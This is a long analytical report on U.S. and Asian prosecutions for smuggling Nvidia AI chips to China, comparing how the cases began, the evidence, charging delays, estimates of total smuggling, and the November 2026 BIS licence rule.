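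In the table, "stated" means an official identified the trigger publicly or in a court document. "Inferred" means the trigger is the most likely one given the dates and documents, and "unstated" means the public evidence is too limited to choose one. The last column shows the time from the last alleged shipment or order to the first known charge.

| Case | Trigger | What supplied the proof | Stopped before export | Delay before first charge |
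|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Monte | Unstated | Export and bank records; messages on seized phones | None reported | About a month |
| Tampa | Unstated | Bank transfers; false contracts; probably the stopped goods | Ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s | Under a month, but ten months after the last completed export |
| Houston | Inferred: the Atlanta detention, or an earlier lead behind it | Opened boxes; undercover agent; insiders; export and bank records; group chats | About $37 million in hardware | About six months for Yuan and Gong; perhaps almost none for Hsu |
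| Supermicro | Unstated | Messages; warehouse footage; false records; Sun's plea | None reported | Ten months after the spring 2025 shipments |
| EarthMade | Unstated | Packing list; bank transfers; an email to a Malaysian official | None reported | Nearly two years |
| Georgia | Stated: anonymous tip (one account credits Nvidia and Supermicro) | Emails; signed certificates; a $20 million payment; phone messages | Both orders failed before delivery | 23 months after the second order |
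| Singapore | Stated: anonymous tip | Alleged false statements to suppliers; other evidence not public | None reported | Between two and 14 months |
| Taiwan | Inferred: a customs stop | Seized servers, phones and account books; two confessions | 56 of 130 servers | Unknown, but under 14 months |

### Counting the triggers

Singapore's case has the clearest origin of the eight, because a minister told reporters about the tip within days of the charges. The origin of the Georgia case is less clear, since CRN found the anonymous email in the charging document, while Lucas credits the two companies. Either way, someone outside government reported the scheme. Companies or private people therefore triggered two of the cases, and no official has attributed any of the eight to a government's own screening.

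Screening may have opened the Houston case, through the Atlanta detention, and the Taiwan case, through the customs stop, but officers could have been acting on an earlier lead both times. The other four cases could have begun in almost any way.

References to partners in official announcements don't fill these gaps, because officials use such language so routinely that it is very weak evidence of who made the first contact. In the Georgia case, the U.S. Department of Justice quotes a Homeland Security official crediting international counterparts and industry. The department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the Supermicro case, quotes an FBI official promising to keep working with private-sector and international partners. At the Houston announcement, another FBI official spoke of "the importance of partnerships",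 as Covering Katy reported.

Two disclosed triggers are also too few to show how cases usually start. If tips opened half of all cases, and officials were equally likely to disclose any kind of trigger, both disclosed triggers would be tips one time in four by chance. If tips opened only a fifth of cases, both would still be tips one time in 25.

### The interview in the Houston case

The Houston case is the hardest to classify because its best-known lead was probably not the first. Fox and O'Neill both report that on 10 May 2025 a representative of the logistics company told agents about the pallets in the Secaucus warehouse, but neither explains why agents were interviewing the representative.

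The representative may have contacted the agents. Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that "a person reported it out of the goodness of their heart", although the magazine found it unclear who had tipped them off. The representative had photographed the men working on the boards, which someone with suspicions might do. There may also have been a grievance. Both affidavits have a footnote stating that the logistics company leased the New Jersey warehouse because of "a pricing dispute", which was to be described later. Neither affidavit describes the dispute or identifies the parties to it.

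Agents may instead have reached the company by investigating Hsu. Covering Katy dates the Atlanta stop to 24 February. Three weeks later, Hsu's next GPUs went from Lenovo's distribution centre to the same logistics company's warehouse in New York. Agents could have asked Lenovo where that load had gone and then visited the company that received it.

Two details support this second route. When the man in China agreed to pay for the missing goods, around 21 May, the undercover agent gave him the details of a government account at a Houston bank. Agents who had started from a New Jersey warehouse eleven days earlier had little reason to choose a Houston bank unless colleagues in Texas were already building a case against Hsu. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, also said Hsu was arrested in May, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered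 chips to China* (2025). The article does not give the day, but if agents arrested him before 10 May, his phone or statements could have led them to the warehouse.

Both accounts could be true, since the representative could have called an agency that already had a file on Hsu. Either way, the May interview did not open the investigation, but agents learned from it where $30 million worth of hardware was.

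### What supplied the proof

Prosecutors have described evidence in seven cases, and in all seven it includes records of purchases, shipments or payments. Singapore's prosecutors have said too little to judge. All of the seven except Tampa also have incriminating emails or messages. People with inside knowledge contributed to the Houston, Supermicro, Georgia and Taiwan cases. Governments stopped goods in only three cases, and only Houston had an undercover agent.

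Officials have said what opened only two of these cases, and both times it was a tip rather than a record or a message. Tips hardly appear as proof, partly because defence lawyers cannot cross-examine an anonymous person, so prosecutors look for other evidence of the same facts. The Georgia tipster sent BIS screenshots of emails, for example, but a jury would find the same emails more convincing if they came from the server maker's own files and an employee vouched for them.

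A method's value as proof is therefore a poor guide to its value for generating leads. An agency that studied only trial evidence might spend its whole budget on phone searches and subpoenas, leaving nothing for the methods that identify suspects.

### How long the charges took

Agents removed the hardware from Secaucus on 13 May 2025. Fox swore his complaint against Benlin Yuan six and a half months later, on 28 November, and O'Neill swore his against Fanyue Gong on 2 December. Hsu was charged sooner if Ganjei's date for the arrest is right, since agents normally need a charge to hold somebody. There is some reason to doubt that date, because KEDT also reports Ganjei as placing Hsu's conviction in November, while the Department of Justice dates the guilty plea to 10 October. Ganjei may have meant a later step, such as the judge's acceptance of the plea.

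In the Supermicro case, ten months passed between the rush of shipments that ended in mid-May 2025 and the indictment of 17 March 2026. The true gap is probably shorter, because Company-1 may have sent more servers to China later in 2025 and the alleged deception continued until December. The charges against Shuwei Shao took longer. Published accounts last describe him discussing an order in July 2025, about 17 months before the court unsealed the new indictment.

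The delays in the Georgia and EarthMade cases were both close to two years, but they may have different causes. BIS had a tip about the Georgia scheme in early 2024, before English placed his second order, so agents spent most of that period gathering proof. Nobody has said when American investigators learned about EarthMade. They may have known from the spring of 2024, when one of the alleged conspirators emailed the Malaysian official, or they may not have found the company until 2026.

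Staffing may explain some of the wait. The Wire China reports that BIS has lost employees steadily since the start of 2025, and CyberScoop cites Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, on the bureau's "chronic underresourcing". But the departures began after the first year of the Georgia investigation, so they can't explain the delay in that year. Nor do they explain why prosecutors acted five weeks after border officers took Matthew Kelly's phone. Agents seem to have lacked evidence of what the men knew until they found it on the phone.

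In the El Monte case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges exports from October 2022 to July 2025. Agents arrested one defendant at the start of August 2025, and the other surrendered the same day, almost three years after the alleged exports began. The delay after the last alleged exports was short by comparison, but that shows only that the business was still running when agents stepped in.

Measured from the alleged start of each scheme, the cases are much more alike.

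| Case | Alleged start | First known charge | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Monte | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Georgia | May 2023 | March 2026 | 34 months |
| Supermicro | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Houston | November 2023 | November 2025 (Yuan) | 24 months |

China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, is the source for when the Supermicro scheme began. The published dates for Tampa and EarthMade are less precise, but both schemes allegedly began in 2023, so they fit the same pattern of roughly two years or more. If prosecutors charged Hsu in May 2025, the Houston figure falls to 18 months.

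Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so delays of this length seldom prevent a prosecution. But they make the export controls much less effective. A server that reached China in early 2024 could have been used to train models for two and a half years before Greg Lui's arrest.

### Goods stopped and goods shipped

The Houston case has the most figures for the value of the goods, and they measure different things. Fox puts Hsu's purchases from Lenovo at $60 million or more, while the Department of Justice puts his exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more. According to Covering Katy, court documents show that he bought or tried to buy $160.8 million in GPUs and paid $53 million for them, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The same article reports that law enforcement stopped $160 million worth, which cannot be right if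 $50 million of the total arrived.

Ganjei said the authorities had seized millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and prevented about $100 million more from going overseas, KEDT reported. The $100 million is close to the $107.8 million worth that Hsu ordered but never paid for, so most of the exports Ganjei counted as prevented were probably GPUs that Hsu never received, not shipments that agents intercepted.

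Agents intercepted about $37 million worth of hardware, mostly in Secaucus. The 32 boards in Atlanta account for roughly $5.9 million of that, at the average price in Hsu's order. Most of the Secaucus goods probably belonged to other buyers. If Hsu bought about $60 million worth of hardware and $50 million worth reached China, the remaining $10 million or so would cover the Atlanta boards but not the 91 H200 boards found in Secaucus, which would have cost about $17 million at the same price.

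The share stopped depends heavily on which of these figures one compares.

| What the comparison covers | Stopped | Reached China | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's GPUs, counting only the Atlanta boards as stopped | $5.9 million | $50 million | 11% |
| Everything agents held in the Houston case | $37 million | At least $50 million | 42% at most |
| Ganjei's estimate, including undelivered orders | $100 million | $50 million | 67% |

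The 42 per cent is an upper limit because the network also shipped for people other than Hsu. In the labelling chat that O'Neill quotes, a worker reported on 29 April 2025 that the group had "finished with all 60", apparently meaning GPU boards. Sixty boards would be worth about $11 million at Hsu's price. They were ready to ship nearly two weeks before agents reached Secaucus, and the affidavits contain no later record of them.

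In Tampa, the stopped goods may have been worth slightly more than the exported ones. At the prices in the other cases, 50 H200s would cost a little over $1 million, and ten supercomputers with eight H100s each might cost $2.8 million. The 400 exported A100s were worth about $3 million. In Taiwan, investigators kept 56 of the 130 servers, or 43 per cent.

The biggest cases sharply lower the overall share of goods that agents stopped. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts roughly $974 million in "diverted chips and servers" across four of the American cases. His total includes the full $160 million from Houston, much of which never left, and uses wire payments instead of the value of the goods for Tampa. Counting only the goods that apparently got through gives about $863 million, of which $810 million comes from the Supermicro and EarthMade cases. Agents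 stopped about $41 million, all of it in Houston and Tampa, which is less than 5 per cent of the two amounts combined.

Including the El Monte case would lower the share a little further, since prosecutors allege exports worth tens of millions of dollars and report no stopped goods. The largest uncertainty is how many of Company-1's servers went to China. If all $2.5 billion worth did, the share falls to about 1.4 per cent. Counting English's failed $170 million order as a success for the authorities would raise the original figure to about 20 per cent, but the sellers reportedly stopped that order.

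The stops cause part of the contrast between large and small cases. A group that loses its hardware early has less money and more reason to quit, so its total stays small. Hsu had ordered 300 boards in January 2025 and might have become a much bigger exporter if the first 32 had reached their destination, whether that was Thailand or somewhere else.

### Whether tips matter most

The two stated triggers only weakly support the idea that tips matter most, but the value of the stopped goods supports it better. About three-quarters by value of what American agents stopped in these cases was in the Secaucus warehouse, and they knew about the pallets because one person told them. Export filings would probably not have led them there in time, because the New York shipping company had not yet received or declared the pallets, and its earlier filings described the goods as adapters.

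The Georgia tip may have achieved less. The server maker had already called English's request odd, and within days of the tip, Nvidia had failed to verify the Thai customer. No account reports that BIS warned either company. But the U.S. Department of Justice describes Nvidia's check as an "additional review", and the timing makes it possible that the government had contacted Nvidia. If it had, the tip helped stop the sale. Otherwise, the sale would have collapsed without the tip, which mainly gave agents three names.

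Tips also failed to produce quick charges in Georgia. An outsider can tell agents that something is wrong but usually can't prove what the buyer intended. The Secaucus information was so useful because it was detailed. The representative could give agents an address, a number of pallets and the date of the next visit, which let them have someone present for it. A tip that a company in Georgia might be sending computer parts to China gave them much less to act on.

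### Whether intelligence sources are missing from view

Tips may seem important only because prosecutors can talk about them. If an American intelligence agency intercepted a message from a buyer in Shenzhen, the government would want to keep that secret. Investigators could use the message to decide whom to watch, then build the case from shipping records and witnesses. In 2013, Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration had used this approach, passing leads from intelligence intercepts to agents around the country and training them to recreate the investigative trail by ordinary means.

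Selective disclosure is very plausible. Both stated triggers were anonymous tips, which are among the easiest leads to reveal because officials can do so without naming anyone. Banks' reports to the Treasury are confidential, and a company that informs on a customer may prefer not to make that public. The four unstated triggers could therefore include more bank and company reports than the stated ones suggest, even if no spy agency was involved.

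There is much less evidence for hidden intelligence in particular. The FBI's counterintelligence division worked on several of the cases, but it routinely investigates the loss of technology to China. In Georgia, agents who received the email first checked that the businesses named in it were real. They probably would not have needed to do that if they had been reading the conspirators' messages for months.

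The shipments that nobody stopped also suggest that any intelligence about the buyers arrived late or was too vague to act on. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025, and EarthMade's trade ran through most of 2024. The government might have let some hardware go to protect a source, but probably not half a billion dollars' worth.

A trial could provide a better test. Prosecutors must notify a defendant if they plan to use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance, and they need a judge's permission to withhold classified material that the defence would otherwise receive. Such requests usually appear on the court docket even when their contents are secret. No known published account of the six American cases mentions one. That counts only slightly against the idea, because most of the defendants have not yet forced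 the government to explain where its evidence came from. Sun's plea may eventually help date the Supermicro investigation, since one of the four counts that China Economic Review lists is conspiracy to obstruct justice. If that count concerns something he did before his arrest, the facts behind it could show when he first suspected that someone was investigating him.

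## What the cases imply about smuggling that went undetected

Several research groups have estimated how many AI chips smugglers have moved to China in total, and their central estimates are in the hundreds of thousands. If these are roughly right, American charges cover a minority of the trade. The share for 2025 could be about 6 per cent or nearly 30 per cent, depending on how one case is counted.

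### Estimates of the total

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would get into China that year (CNAS 2023). Its June 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS 2025), put the 2024 total far higher, at 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

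Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who built the model behind that number, simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy directly from server makers and send part of the hardware on. Nobody knows how many fronts exist or how much they order, so the model repeatedly draws random values from plausible ranges, and the estimate is the spread of the results. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call this data patchy, and several sellers may have been advertising the same hardware.

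The research group Epoch AI gives a fuller estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate of the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a B200 counts as more than one and an A100 as about a third of one. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is 466,000.

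Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips from both the export side and the receiving side. For the export side, it adds up public allegations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces that figure to account for errors and for chips that may never have arrived, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has become public. It puts that share at 25 per cent, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

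A rough calculation shows that the total depends heavily on that guess. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed and all the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. If that is a quarter of the trade, the total is 612,000, not far from Epoch AI's export-side median of 530,000. If it is a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80 per cent, 191,000. Epoch AI bases its 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are reasonable comparisons when nothing better exists but don't measure how often chip smuggling is detected.

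For the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It estimates that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each usually selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median from this side is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging the two sides gives a lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than that of either side alone (180,000 and 230,000) because the simulation rarely draws a very low number for both at once. If both sides share a mistake, the combined range is too narrow.

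ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has also made an estimate. Epoch AI compares the three estimates by number of chips, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese dealers from the same CNAS study, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

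### What trade statistics add

Customs statistics can reveal smuggling that nobody has investigated, because the importing and exporting countries each record the same trade. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

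Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case with about 80,000 chips, or $31,250 per chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips, a bit over a fifth of Epoch AI's total.

The gap could also have an innocent cause. China records where goods were made, whereas an exporting country may record only their next stop. If a factory in Penang sends ordinary servers to China through Singapore, they can appear in China's figures as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as exports to Singapore. Recording goods by origin could also hide smuggling, since China might list a Taiwanese server as Taiwanese even if it came through Malaysia.

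*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher total. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An eight-chip server draws 10 to 14 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 860,000 to 1.2 million chips if none of it went to cooling. The estimate is from December 2026 and may include a year of trade that Epoch AI's does not. It also relies partly on private data, so outsiders cannot check it.

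Their public evidence is that Chinese imports worth at least $11 billion in 2026 look like AI servers. The customs category includes ordinary servers too, but servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips.

Nanos and colleagues overstate the reliability of the public sources when they call them "infallible". Some of the servers could have been legal, because the US government has allowed certain H200 sales to China since December 2025. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China through these sales. That is enough for about 5,000 servers, so legal sales probably explain only a small part of the total.

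### Nvidia's position

In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed reports of it as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop. Early in 2026, Nvidia told The Wire China, more narrowly, that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". That claim is about how buyers can use smuggled chips, and it could be true of the largest data centres even if hundreds of thousands of chips had got through. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told the magazine that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply a cluster of 100,000 chips, but he thought they could still supply research institutes or military users with smaller needs.

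On 1 December 2026, Huang answered questions from House lawmakers for more than eleven hours. According to a committee document relayed by Tangermann (2026) in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, he said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it. He also declined to stand by his earlier denials. Tangermann's headline goes well beyond this testimony, because accepting that smuggling happened is different from admitting that Nvidia sold the chips to China.

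Huang's concession that some chips were diverted to China may have been fairly grudging. The New Indian Express' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026), an AFP story, attributes the account of it to a senior Democrat. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) describes him as largely answering "I do not recall" or "I don't know". *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his defence that Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would help to test that defence.

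Nvidia has not publicly estimated how many chips smugglers have moved, although it has information that outside researchers lack. In late 2025 it audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and the auditors found about 86,000. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but two of the eight data centre operators on its list of visits said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

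The 50,000 missing chips, mostly powerful new models, make up nearly 40 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If none of them went to China, the rough total of 612,000 H100-equivalents falls to about 434,000.

Other reports would raise the total. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments through Chinese companies. These companies allegedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But the claim comes from unnamed people, and it is unclear how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

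### What share of the trade prosecutors have charged

Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips. At $31,250 each, they would have cost $8.75 billion.

The American prosecutions account for a much smaller sum in 2025. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May. About $50 million worth of Hsu's GPUs reached China. Of these, $10.8 million worth left in late 2024, which leaves roughly $39 million for 2025. The two cases add up to about $549 million for the year, or 6.3 per cent of $8.75 billion. The other American cases would probably add less than a percentage point.

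However, the $510 million covers only about three weeks. Epoch AI quotes the indictment as alleging that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Replacing the $510 million with the full $2.5 billion raises the share to 29 per cent.

| Chips smuggled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate | Cost at $31,250 each | Share charged, counting $510 million | Share charged, counting $2.5 billion |
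|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 (low) | $3.4 billion | 16% | 74% |
| 280,000 (median) | $8.75 billion | 6% | 29% |
| 751,000 (high) | $23.5 billion | 2% | 11% |

The percentages in the last column are too high for a single year, because Company-1 bought some of the servers in 2024. If the company spread its purchases evenly over the 18 months to December 2025, about $1.7 billion would fall in 2025 and the middle figure would be 19 per cent.

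The 29 per cent does not support Epoch AI's assumption that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI used the Supermicro case to build its estimate and then applied that assumption, so dividing the size of the case by the estimate partly reproduces the assumption.

The share of a year's smuggling that has led to charges can also change long afterwards. The 140,000 chips that CNAS estimates were smuggled in 2024 would have cost about $3.15 billion at the $22,500 that Hsu paid for each GPU. Until October 2026, American charges over smuggling that can be dated to 2024 came to perhaps 1 per cent of that, mostly from Hsu and ALX Solutions. Then agents arrested Greg Lui, whose company had received $176 million from Malaysia in 2024, and the share rose to 6 or 7 per cent.

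### Why the cases are a biased sample

The American cases come disproportionately from schemes within easy reach of American investigators. Hsu bought from a supplier in North Carolina and used warehouses around New York. ALX and EarthMade were Californian companies, and Janford Realtor had an American bank account. Even in the Supermicro case, where the servers went through Taiwan, one of the alleged organisers was an executive of an American company.

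A trader in Kuala Lumpur could buy Taiwanese-built servers from a local distributor, pay from a Malaysian bank account and ship them to Shenzhen. No American export filing, warehouse worker or bank statement would lead agents to him. The case in Taiwan came close to this pattern, and Taiwanese prosecutors brought it.

Some routes may leave few records outside China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, lists purchases by universities among the routes it has mapped. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, a model developer, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. An American agent would find it very hard to work out who exported servers that had changed hands in this way.

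The bias may be smaller than this suggests. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips, though they do not publish their evidence. If they are right, American investigators are at least looking at the largest source.

Small schemes are probably missing from the prosecuted cases too. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors in China, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. If 70 distributors each sold 36 chips a month, they would sell about 30,000 a year, as many as 17 schemes the size of Hsu's. But a student who carries six chips home in a suitcase is unlikely to interest a federal prosecutor, and seizing his chips would do little to slow the trade. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, also concludes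 that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because they underestimate the range of tactics and how smugglers combine them.

The most recent schemes are the least likely to be public. In the four cases with clear dates, charges came 24 to 34 months after the alleged start. At that pace, a scheme that began in January 2025 would become public between January and November 2027. Courts may also be keeping indictments or guilty pleas secret, as one did with Hsu's. A drop in known schemes that began in 2025 or 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that smuggling had declined.

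Estimates of smuggling also leave out the large amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, which US rules generally permitted until November 2026. Megaspeed, for example, rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. An estimate of how much computing power Chinese developers have should count both, but no smuggling case would reveal the rented part.

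### Why counting the overlaps does not work

Biologists have a way to estimate the size of a population they cannot see, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If the first catch was *n₁*, the second was *n₂* and *m* fish were in both, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If 50 fish are caught, marked and released, and 10 of the 40 fish in a second catch have marks, the lake holds about 50 × 40 / 10, or 200 fish.

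One could try the same method with smuggling. Suppose prosecutors know of 10 schemes, journalists know of 12, and 4 are on both lists. The formula gives 30 schemes in all. The two lists contain 18 different schemes, so 12 would be on neither list.

The method requires the two lists to be independent, and these are not, because journalists read indictments and investigators read newspapers. If two of the four shared schemes were on the journalists' list only because reporters had followed up a court case, an independent search by journalists would have found 10 schemes, two of them on both lists, and the estimate would be 50 schemes.

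It also requires every scheme to have a similar chance of being on a list. Suppose there are 20 schemes with American links and 40 that operate entirely in Asia. Prosecutors and journalists each find 10 of the first group, 5 of them in common, and none of the second. The formula gives 20, when the true number is 60, because schemes that neither prosecutors nor journalists could find don't affect the calculation.

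Epoch AI's own tables show how badly the formula can fail on real data. The export-side table lists 12 sources of chips, the Chinese-side table lists six that can be counted, and five appear in both. The formula gives 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 schemes. The tables already contain 13, so only one smuggling scheme in the world would remain unknown. The overlap is so large because the five shared entries come from reports that describe the same chips at both ends, so they were not detected separately on each side.

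Matching the lists is also hard. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had gone to China in about three months, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. Some of these could be the servers in the Supermicro indictment, but Epoch AI points out that nobody knows how many, since smaller dealers were also selling Supermicro hardware. Even a perfect count of schemes would not give the number of chips, because one scheme may involve six chips and another 80,000.

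### More cases or more smuggling

A rise in prosecutions could mean that investigators are catching a larger share of smuggling schemes or that more schemes exist. The number of cases alone doesn't show what share was caught, since eight cases could be half of 16 schemes or a tenth of 80.

Smuggling probably did grow. The United States tightened its controls in October 2023 and restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025. Both changes gave Chinese buyers more reason to use smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. CyberScoop describes the charges against six men in three weeks in spring 2026 as a tactical success and a warning of how widespread smuggling has become.

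Investigators may have improved too. They learned what to look for from the first cases, and defendants such as Hsu and Sun agreed to help. Large schemes are also easier to detect than small ones, so the growth of the trade could have raised the share that investigators catch. However, BIS was losing staff during the same period. Most of the new charges concern shipments from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much smuggling investigators are catching now.

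Black-market prices might help show whether enforcement is making chips harder to get. If it were, the mark-up in China should rise, unless demand fell at the same time. Reuters found A100s selling at roughly double the usual price in 2023, and Epoch AI puts typical black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. These figures don't suggest that smuggling has become much harder, though they come from a few sellers and cover different chips.

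### BIS's money and staff

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, 64 per cent more. About $55 million was for enforcement. That is around 0.6 per cent of the estimated $8.75 billion cost of the chips smuggled in 2025, and BIS has to use the same money to enforce controls on every other kind of product. CNAS found that enforcement funding had fallen after inflation, even as BIS took on new controls on Russia and on AI chips. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees before the departures that began in 2025, and only some of them were criminal investigators.

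More agents could shorten the time between a tip and an arrest, which was two years in the Georgia case. More analysts could search export filings for companies like ALX before anyone complains about them. More officers abroad could visit more buyers; there were only around ten in 2023. BIS still couldn't search a warehouse in Malaysia, but it could find out sooner which warehouses to ask about.

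Money could also help BIS use secret intelligence. CNAS (September 2025) argued that the bureau needed more secure facilities and classified workstations, and that the government's intelligence was scattered and underused. Spy agencies may be the only American source of information on a deal between a Malaysian trader and a buyer in Shenzhen. If BIS staff cannot easily read those agencies' reports, the servers may be shipped before BIS sees a good lead that another agency already has.

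### The November 2026 licence rule

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS will have to process the applications.

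The requirement would have applied to most of the known routes. Lui allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore, the Tampa group used Malaysia and Thailand, and English's two supposed customers were Thai. In each case the exporter would have had to name the buyer and explain what the chips were for before shipping. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, identifies the Bangkok firm OBON as the reported recipient of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred, so a licensing officer could have asked where OBON planned to run them.

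The rule could also help with sales made entirely outside the United States. It applies to re-exports and to transfers within the five countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so a Malaysian distributor selling to another Malaysian company may need a licence too. If the distributor doesn't apply, BIS may never learn of the sale. But if BIS does find out, it would no longer have to prove that the chips went to China to show that the distributor broke the rules.

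The rule also covers remote access. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue. This could give BIS its first systematic records of a trade that did not appear in criminal cases because it was mostly legal, although a data centre could try to hide a Chinese customer behind a local one.

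The rule will do less to stop smugglers who lie about what they are shipping, since someone who declares chips as adapters won't apply for a licence. It also wouldn't have singled out the New York company's shipments, which were declared as going to Canada, or the 85 A100s bound for Taiwan, because neither place is on the new list. Smugglers can also switch to other countries, as the group in Taiwan did when it set up a route through Japan.

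The exemption for buyers based in the United States also covers foreign companies with an American parent, provided the exporter files certain reports. This makes sense for a large American cloud company with a data centre in Johor, but a smuggler could also set up an American company, like Hao Global or Janford Realtor, and claim that it was opening a data centre in Malaysia. The reports would give investigators a name and address to check, if BIS has enough staff to read them.

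The bureau may find it harder to detect smuggling if its budget stays the same, because staff reviewing thousands of honest applications from Singapore have less time to look for exporters who smuggle chips without applying. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues, and the halt could reduce the bureau's workload for a while. Trade statistics for 2027 should show whether the chips have stopped moving or taken another route. If China's imports of expensive servers from Malaysia and Indonesia collapse while those from Japan rise, investigators will know to look at Japan next.
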